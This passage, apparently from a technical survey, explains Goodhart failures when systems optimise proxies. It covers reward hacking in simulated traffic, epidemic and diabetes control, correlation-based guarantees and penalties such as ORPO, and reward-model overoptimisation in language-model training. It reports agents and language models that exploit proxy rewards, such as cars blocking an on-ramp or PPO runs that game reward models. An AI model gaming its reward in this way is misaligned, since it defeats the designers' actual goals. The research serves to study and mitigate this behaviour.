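Pan and colleagues checked whether these proxies failed because they were barely related to their goals. They measured the Pearson correlation between proxy and goal over 30 simulated runs of an agent less than 1% of the way through training, and again over 30 runs of the version with the highest proxy score.

Goodhart failures occurred even when the correlation was clearly positive. The correlation was lower for trained agents than for early ones, but still high. Among the cases tested, only the speed proxy in the merging task had a negative correlation. However, the most highly correlated pairs showed no failures, and negatively correlated pairs showed the worst ones. So a more closely correlated proxy seemed safer, but a positive correlation wasn't enough to prevent failures.

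This evidence is fairly weak. With 30 runs, a measured correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.17 to 0.73. Pan and colleagues also designed the proxies themselves, and nine cases are too few to show how high a correlation needs to be.

Each correlation also describes the runs of a single agent. Suppose an early agent averages 50 on both proxy and goal, and the trained agent averages 80 on the proxy and 20 on the goal. Within each agent's 30 runs, a higher proxy score may still go with a higher goal score, so both correlations could be high even though training raised the proxy and lowered the goal. For training, the relevant correlation is across the different policies the agent might adopt, and 30 runs of one policy don't measure it.

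The speed proxy shows how much the reference distribution matters. Laidlaw and colleagues also studied average speed as a proxy for commuting time, but they measured the correlation over individual moments of simulated human driving and found it clearly positive, since faster traffic usually gets people home sooner. The other study found a negative correlation for the same kind of proxy. The results probably differ because cars rarely stop on the ramp for long when people drive them. A designer who looked only at ordinary driving would have had a good reason to choose average speed.

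### A guarantee that depends on correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues build this dependence into their definitions. They call a proxy r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the goal under the base policy, such as a model of human driving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower average goal score than the base policy.

The definition requires a positive correlation because otherwise training on the opposite of the goal would count as hacking a proxy, even though nobody would have considered it a proxy. It uses the base policy as a threshold because otherwise it would be unclear whether a mediocre result counts. The definition is also much less demanding than unhackability.

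The shares of time that a policy spends in each combination of situation and action make up its occupancy measure, in which later moments usually count for somewhat less. To compare the occupancy measures of two policies, Laidlaw and colleagues use the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_x \frac{(p(x) - q(x))^2}{q(x)}$$

Here q(x) is the share of time the base policy spends on combination x, and p(x) is the new policy's share. Dividing by q(x) makes the divergence very large when the new policy often does something the base policy rarely does.

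For example, suppose a car spends 1% of its time stopped on the ramp under the base policy and 50% under the new policy. The chi-squared divergence is about 24, and the KL divergence is 1.6. If the car were stopped only 0.01% of the time under the base policy, the chi-squared divergence would be about 2,500, but the KL divergence would only rise to 3.9. Chi-squared therefore deters extreme behaviour much more strongly, and an ordinary correlation is least informative for such behaviour.

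Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how well the new policy does. Let G be its improvement over the base policy in average goal score, and P its improvement in average proxy score. We measure each in standard deviations of that score under the base policy. Then

$$G \geq \frac{1}{r}\left(P - \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}\right)$$

This follows from splitting the proxy into r times the goal plus a leftover part. Under the base policy, the leftover part is uncorrelated with the goal and has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). When behaviour changes, the average of any quantity can shift by at most its standard deviation times √χ². So the leftover part can contribute at most √(1 − r²) × √χ² to the proxy's improvement, and the rest must come from the goal.

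Gans's example of a language model with three outputs illustrates how useful the guarantee is. Each output is a single step, so the occupancy measure is how often the model gives each one. The average goal value starts at 0.743, and the correlation is 0.88. If the model always gives output A, the bound guarantees an average of at least 0.83, and the actual value is 0.90. If it always gives output C, which has a higher reward than A, the bound guarantees only 0.37, and the actual value is 0.40. A designer who computed these bounds would know that always giving A would raise the average goal value and that always giving C might lower it, without measuring the goal for either output separately.

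### How much a tighter proxy helps

The bound suggests training the system to maximise the proxy minus a penalty for leaving familiar behaviour. In standardised units, the penalty is √(1 − r²) × √χ², where r is the correlation. The factor √(1 − r²) falls from 0.87 at a correlation of 0.5 to 0.44 at 0.9 and 0.14 at 0.99, so a more closely correlated proxy needs a weaker penalty.

Suppose a new policy always does something that the base policy does only some of the time, and this raises the proxy by one standard deviation. The bound guarantees that the new policy won't do worse on the goal if the base policy behaves this way at least 43% of the time when the proxy's correlation with the goal is 0.5, 16% at 0.9, or 2% at 0.99. A higher correlation extends the guarantee to much rarer behaviour, but even at 0.99 it doesn't cover something the base policy does once in a thousand steps.

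The bound can guarantee a larger improvement in the goal when the proxy is more closely correlated with it. The factor of 1/r in front of the bound is larger for looser proxies, but this doesn't reverse the result, because a policy can't raise the proxy by more than √χ². The largest improvement the bound can guarantee is 0.27 × √χ² at a correlation of 0.5, 0.63 × √χ² at 0.9 and 0.87 × √χ² at 0.99.

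The guarantee doesn't apply to policies that do anything the base policy never does, which excludes useful new strategies as well as harmful ones. It may also be too pessimistic to allow any progress. For every correlation below 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some policy improves both proxy and goal, but no policy gets a guarantee above zero. The safest choice is then to keep the base policy, which avoids reward hacking but gains nothing from training.

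### What the penalty achieved

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in the traffic, epidemic and diabetes simulators, among others. Their method, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), is harder to implement than an ordinary penalty because nobody can compute the occupancy measure exactly in a large simulator. ORPO trains a second network to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's, and uses that network's output to estimate the divergence.

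The table gives median goal scores over five training runs. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Traffic | Diabetes | Epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2,280 | −72,600 | −12.26 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −57,380 | −599,000 | −29.57 |
| Trained on the proxy, best penalty | −1,150 | −47,600 | −10.24 |
| Trained on the goal itself | −930 | −43,400 | −2.65 |

Training on the proxy alone made the traffic score 25 times worse than that of simulated human driving, because the autonomous cars blocked the on-ramp. With the best penalty for departing from familiar behaviour, training on the same proxies achieved 84% of the improvement that training on the goal would have brought in traffic, and 86% in diabetes control. A proxy that fails badly without this penalty can therefore still be very useful if the system stays close to familiar behaviour.

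The epidemic result is much weaker, at 21% of the possible improvement. The proxy leaves out political cost, and a penalty can't supply that missing information.

The results also depended on what the penalty measured. Designers commonly penalise changes in how the system acts in each situation, as in language-model training, and ignore which situations it ends up in. In the diabetes simulator, the best score with this kind of penalty was −73,400, slightly worse than the base policy. Giving a little less insulin at every step barely changes the individual actions, but over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in the goal.

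Pan and colleagues may have run into a version of the same problem when they tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. In the merging task with the speed proxy, two of their three detectors rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one only 53% and 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The penalty's failure rate was less alarming in the traffic simulator, but it still wasn't fully reliable. Penalising the KL divergence between the situations the two policies reached gave a good median score of −1,340, but the standard deviation across the five runs was 22,600, so at least one run must have gone very badly. The chi-squared penalty on situations and actions together had a standard deviation of only 50.

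### Preparing for the worst goal that fits the correlation

A given correlation is compatible with many different goals. Liu and colleagues consider all of them at once. They train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst goal that has correlation r with the proxy, which gives a sharper limit:

$$G \geq rP - \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - P^2}$$

The new term, P², subtracts the part of the behavioural change that shows up in the proxy score. The designer can observe that part, so a loss can go unnoticed only in the rest. In Gans's example, this raises the guaranteed average from 0.83 to 0.85 for output A and from 0.37 to 0.40, the true value, for output C.

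Liu and colleagues' method did much better than ORPO in the worst case. In traffic, its worst-case score was 268 standard deviations below the base policy's average, compared with about 19,600 for ORPO. In the diabetes simulator, the two figures were 1.7 and 27.5.

The base policy would score zero on this measure, so none of these policies was guaranteed to be better than no training at all. A worst-case loss of thousands of standard deviations mostly reflects goals that no designer would have. For example, a goal might assign a catastrophic penalty to one rare traffic pattern and still have the required correlation with the proxy.

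The improvement on the simulators' actual goals was much smaller. In traffic, the new method scored −750, worse than ORPO's −666, although both beat the base policy's −1,004 in these experiments. The new method did better than ORPO in the epidemic simulator, with −11.0 against −12.8, and slightly better in diabetes. But Liu and colleagues also ran a version of ORPO in which they trained the second network more thoroughly, and it nearly matched the new method in both the epidemic and diabetes simulators. So most of the gain on the actual goals in those two simulators seems to have come from estimating the divergence more accurately.

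A variant of the method assumes that the goal is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars, with unknown weights. Under this assumption, the worst case was 0.20 standard deviations better than the base policy in traffic and 0.65 better in the epidemic simulator. When Liu and colleagues instead used the features of the true goal, some of which the designer had left out, the worst cases were slightly worse than the base policy, by 0.12 in traffic and 0.17 in the epidemic simulator. Knowing the goal's features therefore seems to help far more than knowing the correlation alone, provided the list of features is complete.

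### Choosing r when the goal is unmeasured

All of these methods require the correlation between proxy and goal, which a designer can't calculate if they can't measure the goal.

The objection is weaker when the goal is expensive but possible to measure. The definition requires the correlation only under the base policy, ordinary behaviour that a designer can often observe safely. For example, a city could survey a sample of drivers about their commuting times, even if it couldn't repeat the survey for every policy an agent tries in training.

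A small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty, though. If 30 independent observations give a correlation of 0.9, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.95, and the strength of the penalty ranges from 0.60 down to 0.31. The designer can use the low end of the interval, since the true correlation is unlikely to fall below it. Liu and colleagues note that the worst case improves as r increases, as long as the new policy does better on the proxy than the base policy. Underestimating r therefore still gives a valid guarantee, but makes the system more cautious.

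If nobody can measure the goal even on ordinary behaviour, r is a guess. Liu and colleagues say there is currently no principled method for choosing it and suggest starting with a moderate value, because policies trained with r set to 0.3 or 0.4 were the most robust across a range of possible correlations. In traffic, when the correlation was really 0.9, the policy trained for 0.3 had a worst case of −22, while the policy trained for 0.9 had a worst case of −9,330. With perfect training, the policy trained for 0.9 would have had the better worst case, so the result suggests that training was unreliable with a light penalty. That is a good practical reason for caution, but it doesn't show that moderate values are right in general.

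The objection also applies to the experiments. Laidlaw and colleagues tried penalties of many different strengths and reported the one with the best goal score. A designer who can't measure the goal couldn't choose a strength this way, and would probably get worse results than those in their table. Laidlaw and colleagues also found that the chi-squared and occupancy penalties worked over a fairly wide range of strengths, which makes a poor guess less harmful.

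### Repairing the proxy with human feedback

Another approach is to collect information about the goal where the proxy is most likely to be wrong. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train a policy on the proxy, then ask whether a run from that policy is better than a run from a reference policy. They use the answers to train a network that learns a correction to add to the proxy. They then train a new policy on the corrected proxy and repeat the process.

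In the merging task, for example, a person would compare a run in which cars merge with one in which they sit on the ramp. The person would presumably prefer the first, and the correction would learn to lower the reward for blocking the ramp. The rest of the proxy might need little change, since average speed is a reasonable measure of most other driving.

The method encourages small corrections like this. When the proxy already ranks two runs correctly, training discourages any change to their scores. When it ranks them wrongly, the method mostly lowers the worse run's score instead of raising the better one's, on the assumption that harmful proxies usually give too much credit to bad behaviour. This restriction fades over successive rounds in case the assumption is wrong.

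Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on traffic, epidemic and diabetes control, and on a simple game about watering tomatoes. The method's policies beat the reference policy in all four. It matched or outperformed every alternative they tried, including Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties and learning a reward entirely from preferences. It was also quicker, and after two rounds of corrections it was clearly ahead everywhere except in traffic, where it tied with one alternative and never gained a statistically significant lead over all of them.

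A penalty keeps the system close to the reference policy, so a poor reference policy limits how much the system can improve. The repair method needs the reference policy only for comparison, and it continued to do well even when that policy was randomly initialised. In effect, the repair method corrects the proxy on the behaviour that optimisation produces, where an ordinary correlation is least informative.

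But the method needs someone who can recognise a better result. In these experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues generated the preferences from the simulator's true goal, with some random error, instead of collecting them from people, because asking experts for so many judgments would have been too expensive. A single run in the diabetes simulator covers 20 days of glucose readings and insulin doses, in 5,760 five-minute steps. A doctor comparing two such records might make systematic mistakes that random error doesn't capture.

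A repaired proxy can also fail when a policy is trained on it for longer. In the traffic and epidemic simulators, longer training on the final corrected reward gave equal or better results. In the diabetes simulator, training well beyond the amount used during the repairs eventually made the patient's results worse. A designer who plans to keep training would therefore need to keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes.

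## Reward models for language models

Researchers can write a formula for the goal in a traffic simulator, but nobody can write one for how helpful a reply is. Developers of language models therefore use a reward model's score as the proxy, either to choose among replies or to train the language model.

### Learning scores from comparisons

Developers usually build a reward model by taking a language model and adding a final layer that outputs a single number. They then collect pairs of replies to the same prompt and ask people to mark the better one. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the standard way to turn these choices into scores, which is the Bradley–Terry model. If replies A and B have scores s_A and s_B, the probability that people prefer A is

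$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

A reply that scores 2 has a 73% chance of being chosen over one that scores 1, and an 88% chance over one that scores 0. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

To check the reward model, developers set some pairs aside and measure its accuracy, which is how often it gives the higher score to the reply people preferred. Guessing would get 50%. Accuracy became the usual measure of how closely a reward model tracks its target, largely because it is easy to measure. Developers already have the pairs, and scoring them takes far less computation than training a language model to see how it turns out. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, add that when training turns out badly, developers can't tell from the result whether the reward model or the training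 process was at fault. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, finds that most benchmarks for reward models still use accuracy.

Accuracy is closely related to correlation. If the proxy and the goal are jointly normal and both replies in a pair are random draws, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

For randomly drawn pairs, an accuracy of 75% corresponds to a correlation of 0.71, and 66% corresponds to 0.48. But benchmark pairs are rarely drawn at random. Many contrast a good reply with a clearly flawed one, which is easier than ranking several decent replies.

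### How the goal rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of how far replies can be optimised against a reward model before it stops being a good guide to their quality. Buying enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised replies against the small models and scored the results with the gold model.

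They measured optimisation pressure by the KL divergence between the original language model and the optimised one. For best-of-n selection, there is a formula:

$$D_{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This gives 0.6 nats for 4 drafts, 3.6 for 100 and 10.0 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues define the distance d as the square root of the divergence, and found that the gold score followed two simple curves:

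$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. With both methods, the gold score rises to a peak and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. The best-of-n curve was chosen using data for up to 1,000 drafts, and it still fit well when tested on up to 60,000.

The α term matches the earlier formula for choosing the best of n candidates, where the gain also grows roughly in proportion to d. Under that formula the gold score would never fall, so β must reflect something else, which Gao and colleagues think is mostly extremal failure. For example, a reward model trained only on cases where longer answers were better may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

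β therefore matters a great deal for how much pressure a designer can apply. Suppose a better reward model halves β and leaves α unchanged. With best-of-n selection, the peak gain doubles, and so does the distance at which it occurs, which means the divergence quadruples. If the shop's replies were best with 19 drafts before, they would now be best with about 8,000.

Larger reward models had smaller β in these experiments. In reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same across reward model sizes, so a larger model mainly delayed and raised the peak. More data also helped, although reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many comparisons made a substantial difference, but training on the same comparisons four times made none. There was also weak evidence that two reward models with the same error on held-out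 pairs withstand optimisation equally well, even if one reached that error through size and the other through data. This would support using held-out tests to measure tightness.

A larger language model didn't exploit the reward model any faster. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started with a higher gold score, but both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence. In Pan and colleagues' simulators, by contrast, larger networks often found harmful strategies that smaller ones missed. Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes, though, and they warn that their curves may not hold for systems capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy.

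KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much pressure different methods put on the proxy. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n selection to achieve the same gain, because some of the changes it makes to the language model have nothing to do with the reward. In a post on measuring Goodhart's law, OpenAI reported that in tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n selection would need about 60,000 drafts to reach the same divergence, but it wouldn't necessarily put the same pressure on the proxy. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

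A penalty on divergence didn't help in their experiments either. It kept the language model closer to its starting point, but the gold score at any given divergence was no better, so stopping training early would have worked just as well. They note that this result may depend on the training settings.

They were more optimistic about replacing the reward model during training. If developers cover the same total distance in k rounds and train a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each one, the fitted curve implies an extra gain of β × d × log k. This gain was calculated rather than measured, and the calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round. It is consistent with Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' success in gradually repairing proxies for simulated tasks.

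The biggest limitation is that the gold model is itself a proxy. People make mistakes and disagree, and a reply can look good to them without being good. The experiments measure how much a small reward model differs from a large one, but not how much either differs from what people want.

### How much more preference data helps

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how these results depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K nats, they argue, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

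$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, \, K)}$$

In this argument, the quality of each possible reply is an independent draw from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies and give no information about the others. The largest possible gain from the data is therefore the value of the best of 2M draws, which grows roughly as the square root of log M. The divergence limit also caps the gain, at √(2K) standard deviations for a model that stays within K nats of the original.

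The rule suggests that a designer should increase K by as much as log M increases, so doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 more nats. For best-of-n selection, twice as many comparisons therefore justify about twice as many drafts. The rule doesn't give the right starting number of drafts, because that depends on how well comparisons for one prompt carry over to others, which the theory represents by an unknown constant.

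Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs, then trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. They looked for the number of drafts, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score. For the smallest reward model, the proposed rule explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak score as the number of pairs increased. A rule in which the peak score grows in proportion to the number of pairs explained only 57%.

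The returns from adding comparisons therefore diminish sharply. If the fitted curve continued, repeating the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would require increasing the total to about 1.2 billion. That figure is very uncertain, because a curve based on log M instead of the square root of log M fit the smallest model almost equally well (99.0%) and would require only 150 million. The tests without label noise did favour the square root for the larger reward models.

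The good fit is also weaker evidence for the theory than it seems. Taken literally, the theory allows no gain on replies that don't appear in the comparisons, yet the experiments used new prompts with new replies. The reward models must have learned general features of good replies, and the theory accounts for this only through its unknown constant. The theory also explains why gains level off but not why they reverse. Its ideal proxy is the best possible estimate of each reply's quality, and optimising such an estimate harder never lowers the expected goal value.

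Accuracy also has a problem, because a low score may just reflect noisy labels. In one robustness check, Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed 33.6% of the labels, to imitate human inconsistency. The same general pattern held, but even a perfect reward model would agree with only about 66% of the resulting labels.

### Whether accuracy predicts training results

These experiments suggest that better reward models allow more optimisation, but they don't show that a designer choosing among several reward models should pick the most accurate one.

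Wen and colleagues tested this with ten reward models built from Llama-3-8B, an open language model. They reversed a different share of the training labels for each one. They then used each reward model in turn as the gold standard and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared the improvement from optimising the proxy with that from optimising the gold model directly.

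The rank correlation between accuracy and this result was 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. So accuracy was useful, but reward models with similar accuracy could give quite different results. If the proxy were the goal plus normally distributed noise, an accuracy of 75% would always mean that half of the gain in the proxy score was real. In practice, the relationship varied with the gold model. With one, the gold score hardly fell as optimisation increased. With another, it fell for nearly all the proxies, including some of similar accuracy. The ten models differed only in random label errors, while reward models from different developers differ in many more ways.

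*RewardBench 2* covers a much wider range of models. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them real user questions that no earlier test had used. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct reply out of four, so guessing gets 25%. Malik and colleagues scored 113 reward models on it, then used each one to choose among 16 replies to each question from seven other tests, in areas such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. The correlation between the benchmark score and the average result on the seven tests was 0.87. This is impressive, although a high correlation is easier to get when the models vary widely in quality, as these did.

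The results for reinforcement learning were much less encouraging. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train the same language model with PPO. Very low benchmark scores went with worse results, but suitable reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave about the same result.

Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the language model. The biggest problem arose when the reward model and the language model were built from different starting models, even ones from the same broader family. Training the reward model on different prompts than the language model also hurt. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying the recipe for a high-scoring reward model to one's own language model, instead of using the finished reward model.

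Their design probably also hides some Goodhart failures. They report the best version of the language model from any point in training, across a variety of settings, so a reward model that helps early and does harm later can still look good.

The difference between the two methods makes sense because reinforcement learning changes the replies themselves and keeps moving towards whatever the reward model overrates. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), for example, three reward models performed about equally well in best-of-n selection, but two of them quickly led to reward hacking when used for PPO. Testing the models only with best-of-n selection would not have revealed this problem.

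Some developers avoid a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and related methods train the language model directly on the preference pairs. The language model then has an implicit reward for each reply, which depends on how much more likely the reply has become since training began. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three such methods on summarising Reddit posts, using models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged whether the models' summaries were better than human-written ones.

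Quality again rose and then fell as the models moved further from where they started. With the loosest limits on divergence, it often peaked after only a quarter of the training data. For two of the methods, the accuracy of the implicit reward had little or no relation to the quality of the summaries. For the third, IPO, the relation was weakly positive, but only because larger models had both higher accuracy and better summaries. Among models of the same size, accuracy did not predict summary quality. The same-size comparison is the relevant one because designers usually choose among options at a fixed size and budget. The finding may not carry over fully to ordinary RLHF, which uses a separate reward model instead of an implicit reward.

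### Accurate scores that barely differ

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies another reason why accuracy can be misleading. Accuracy depends only on which reply gets the higher score, but reinforcement learning also depends on how much higher it is. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to every reply the language model is likely to produce, it provides very little training signal, even if it ranks the replies perfectly.

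Suppose the shop's chatbot gives three replies to a question equally often. Reply A solves the problem, B solves half of it, and C is useless.

| Reply | Goal | Accurate but flat reward | Cruder reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.48 | 0.5 |

The flat reward ranks all three pairs correctly, while the cruder one gets one pair wrong by ranking C above B. The further a reply's reward is above the average, the more reinforcement learning increases the reply's probability. The average is 0.5 for both rewards, but A is only 0.02 above it with the flat reward and 0.5 above it with the cruder one.

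In a simple model where training adjusts each reply's probability directly, the average goal value at first rises in proportion to the covariance between reward and goal. This is

$$r \times \text{sd(reward)} \times \text{sd(goal)}$$

where sd is the standard deviation across the three replies. The flat reward has a correlation of 1 but a standard deviation of only 0.016. The cruder reward has a correlation of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.41, so the chatbot improves 12.5 times as fast at first. Both rewards eventually lead to A, and the cruder reward's mistake about B and C costs little along the way.

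For best-of-n selection, where only the order of the scores matters, the flat reward is the better choice.

Razin and colleagues prove a more general version of this for language models. The time needed to raise the expected goal value by a given amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward's variance, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time 10 times as long. The variance here is across replies to the same prompt, weighted by how likely the language model is to give them.

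Multiplying all the scores by 25 would fix the example, and some training algorithms, such as GRPO, rescale the scores for each prompt automatically. Rescaling helps less when a reward model uses most of its range on replies that the language model rarely gives. If gibberish scores −1 and every sensible reply scores about 0.5, stretching the scores also makes the occasional piece of gibberish dominate training. Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them, so their results don't just reflect different units.

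They tested the theory on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a separate reward model as the goal. They trained five reward models with different shares of on-policy pairs, which are pairs of replies from the language model they were about to train. The other pairs were off-policy, with replies from other models. They also made a flattened version of the goal that ranked every pair correctly but whose scores had less variance.

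| Reward model | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.62 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.44 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |
| Flattened goal | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |
| The goal itself | 100% | 100% | 0.26 |

The flattened goal led to much slower improvement than less accurate reward models did. Early in training, one of the proxies worked better than the goal itself. After one pass through the data, the improvement in the goal had a correlation of 0.83 with the reward's variance and −0.28 with on-policy accuracy. A simple average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94, as the covariance formula would suggest.

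These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, and the negative one is largely due to the flattened goal, which no developer would make on purpose. On-policy accuracy and variance rank the five ordinary reward models identically, so the experiment can't show which mattered more for them. It gives stronger practical evidence against relying on off-policy accuracy. A designer who did so would have picked the reward model with no on-policy training, which had the lowest variance and the lowest on-policy accuracy of the five. Razin and colleagues found that reward models like this one worked poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

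High variance isn't enough either, because errors add variance too. Another experiment used four public reward models to train several language models. The least accurate reward model on the original RewardBench had the highest variance for every language model and produced the largest gains in its own score, but not the largest gains in the goal. The best reward model also differed between language models, so no single ranking would have been right for all of them.

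The advantage of a less accurate reward model also tends to be temporary. With longer training, gains from optimizing the proxies levelled off sooner than gains from optimizing the goal itself, and sometimes reversed. Accurate reward models usually reached a given goal score with less divergence from the original model. Accuracy therefore still affects how far a model can safely be trained, even though variance mostly affects the speed of training.

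### What to test besides accuracy

A designer should at least measure accuracy on replies from the language model they plan to train, using the prompts they plan to train it on. The shop could generate pairs of replies to real customer questions and ask an expert which reply in each pair is better. A few hundred pairs would give only a rough estimate. With 400 pairs and a true accuracy of 66%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 5 percentage points either way, which is more than the gap between most of Razin and colleagues' reward models.

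Wen and colleagues' results give little support to this advice. When they replaced the benchmark's replies with ones from the language model they were training, the benchmark's rank correlation with PPO results rose only from 0.61 to 0.65, within the margin of error, and its correlation with best-of-n results fell from 0.75 to 0.64. But all ten of their reward models came from that same language model and had similar training data. On-policy tests should matter more when the reward models being compared have different origins, as in Malik and colleagues' study.

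The quality of the replies in each pair mattered more than which model wrote them. For PPO, accuracy best predicted the result when the test compared near-top replies with middling ones. For best-of-n selection, comparing middling replies with poor ones was more useful. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because PPO pushes the language model further, so more of the replies the reward model scores during training are very good. A designer planning heavy optimisation should therefore test whether the reward model can distinguish excellent replies from adequate ones. This test takes more effort because those pairs are harder for people to judge.

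Comparing five replies per prompt instead of two also raised the correlation between accuracy and PPO results, from 0.64 to 0.67. But when Wen and colleagues held the number of human comparisons fixed, the extra replies brought no significant advantage for PPO.

The spread of scores is much easier to check than accuracy because it requires no human judgments. A designer can generate several replies to each prompt and see how much their scores vary. Training will probably be slow if the scores hardly vary. Even if they vary a lot, the designer still needs the accuracy test to find out whether the differences match human judgments.

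Some ranking errors, like the cruder reward's mistake about B and C, do no harm in training, and some even help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) therefore proposes versions of accuracy that count harmful errors more heavily. These usually predicted the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was still sometimes weak.

*R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing a reply. Accuracy on three benchmarks correlated only weakly with the results of training (0.22 to 0.38). On one of those benchmarks, a score that also measured whether the reasoning was sound had a correlation of 0.95. A plausible explanation is that a reward model that picks the right reply for a bad reason will fail on new replies. But the comparison includes the researchers' own reward models, which they had designed to reason better, so the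 result needs independent confirmation.

The choice of statistic can also make a benchmark look much better than it is. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can adapt to individual users, compares its ranking of reward models with their ranking after PPO. Agreement between the two rankings is 0.93 by NDCG, a common measure, but 0.37 by Spearman's coefficient. NDCG gives most of its weight to the top of the ranking and can be well above zero even for a random order. The Spearman coefficients are all multiples of 1/35, which suggests that only six reward models were compared, and with so few, a coefficient of 0.37 could easily be chance.

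None of these tests is reliable enough to replace a trial run. A designer planning to use reinforcement learning can train briefly with each of the two or three most promising reward models and compare the results on a held-out measure, such as expert judgments of a few hundred responses. Because a reward model that works well at first can fail later, the designer should repeat the check during training, and stop or collect new comparisons when the held-out measure no longer improves.

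## Short-term metrics for long-term results in online experiments

Firms that run streaming services, search engines and social networks can often measure their goal, but the measurement comes late and is very noisy. A streaming service may want its members to stay for years, yet it has to decide this month which of two ranking models should choose the films on their home page. So it judges the models by something faster, such as how much people watch in the first two weeks. (Whether staying is good for the members is a separate matter.)

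Firms compare two versions of a product by running an A/B test. They randomly assign users to the current version or the new one, then compare the two groups' averages on a metric. The difference estimates the new version's treatment effect on that metric. Because the assignment is random, only the new version or chance can explain the difference.

Most improvements are so small that random variation can easily hide them. Suppose 90% of members renew, and a better ranking model would raise that to 90.1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, the firm needs about 1.4 million users in each group, and it has to wait until their memberships come up for renewal. An effect a tenth as large would take 100 times as many users.

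No platform can measure long-term results for every idea. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. It reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to 100,000 or more experiments a year, and typical experiments last between three days and three months.

### Correlation across users and across experiments

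A firm running an A/B test is choosing between changes to its product, so a short-term proxy is useful if the changes that raise it also raise the long-term goal. The relevant correlation is therefore between treatment effects on the proxy and on the goal, with each experiment as a data point. Finding a metric that predicts which users will stay is not enough, because that correlation is measured across users.

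The two correlations can even have opposite signs. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou et al., 2024) gives the example of clicks and purchases. Users who click more may also buy more, but a change that makes a site more "clickbaity" can raise clicks and lower purchases. Similarly, people with a lot of free time tend to be active this week and still be users next year, but making someone more active this week won't necessarily keep them as a user.

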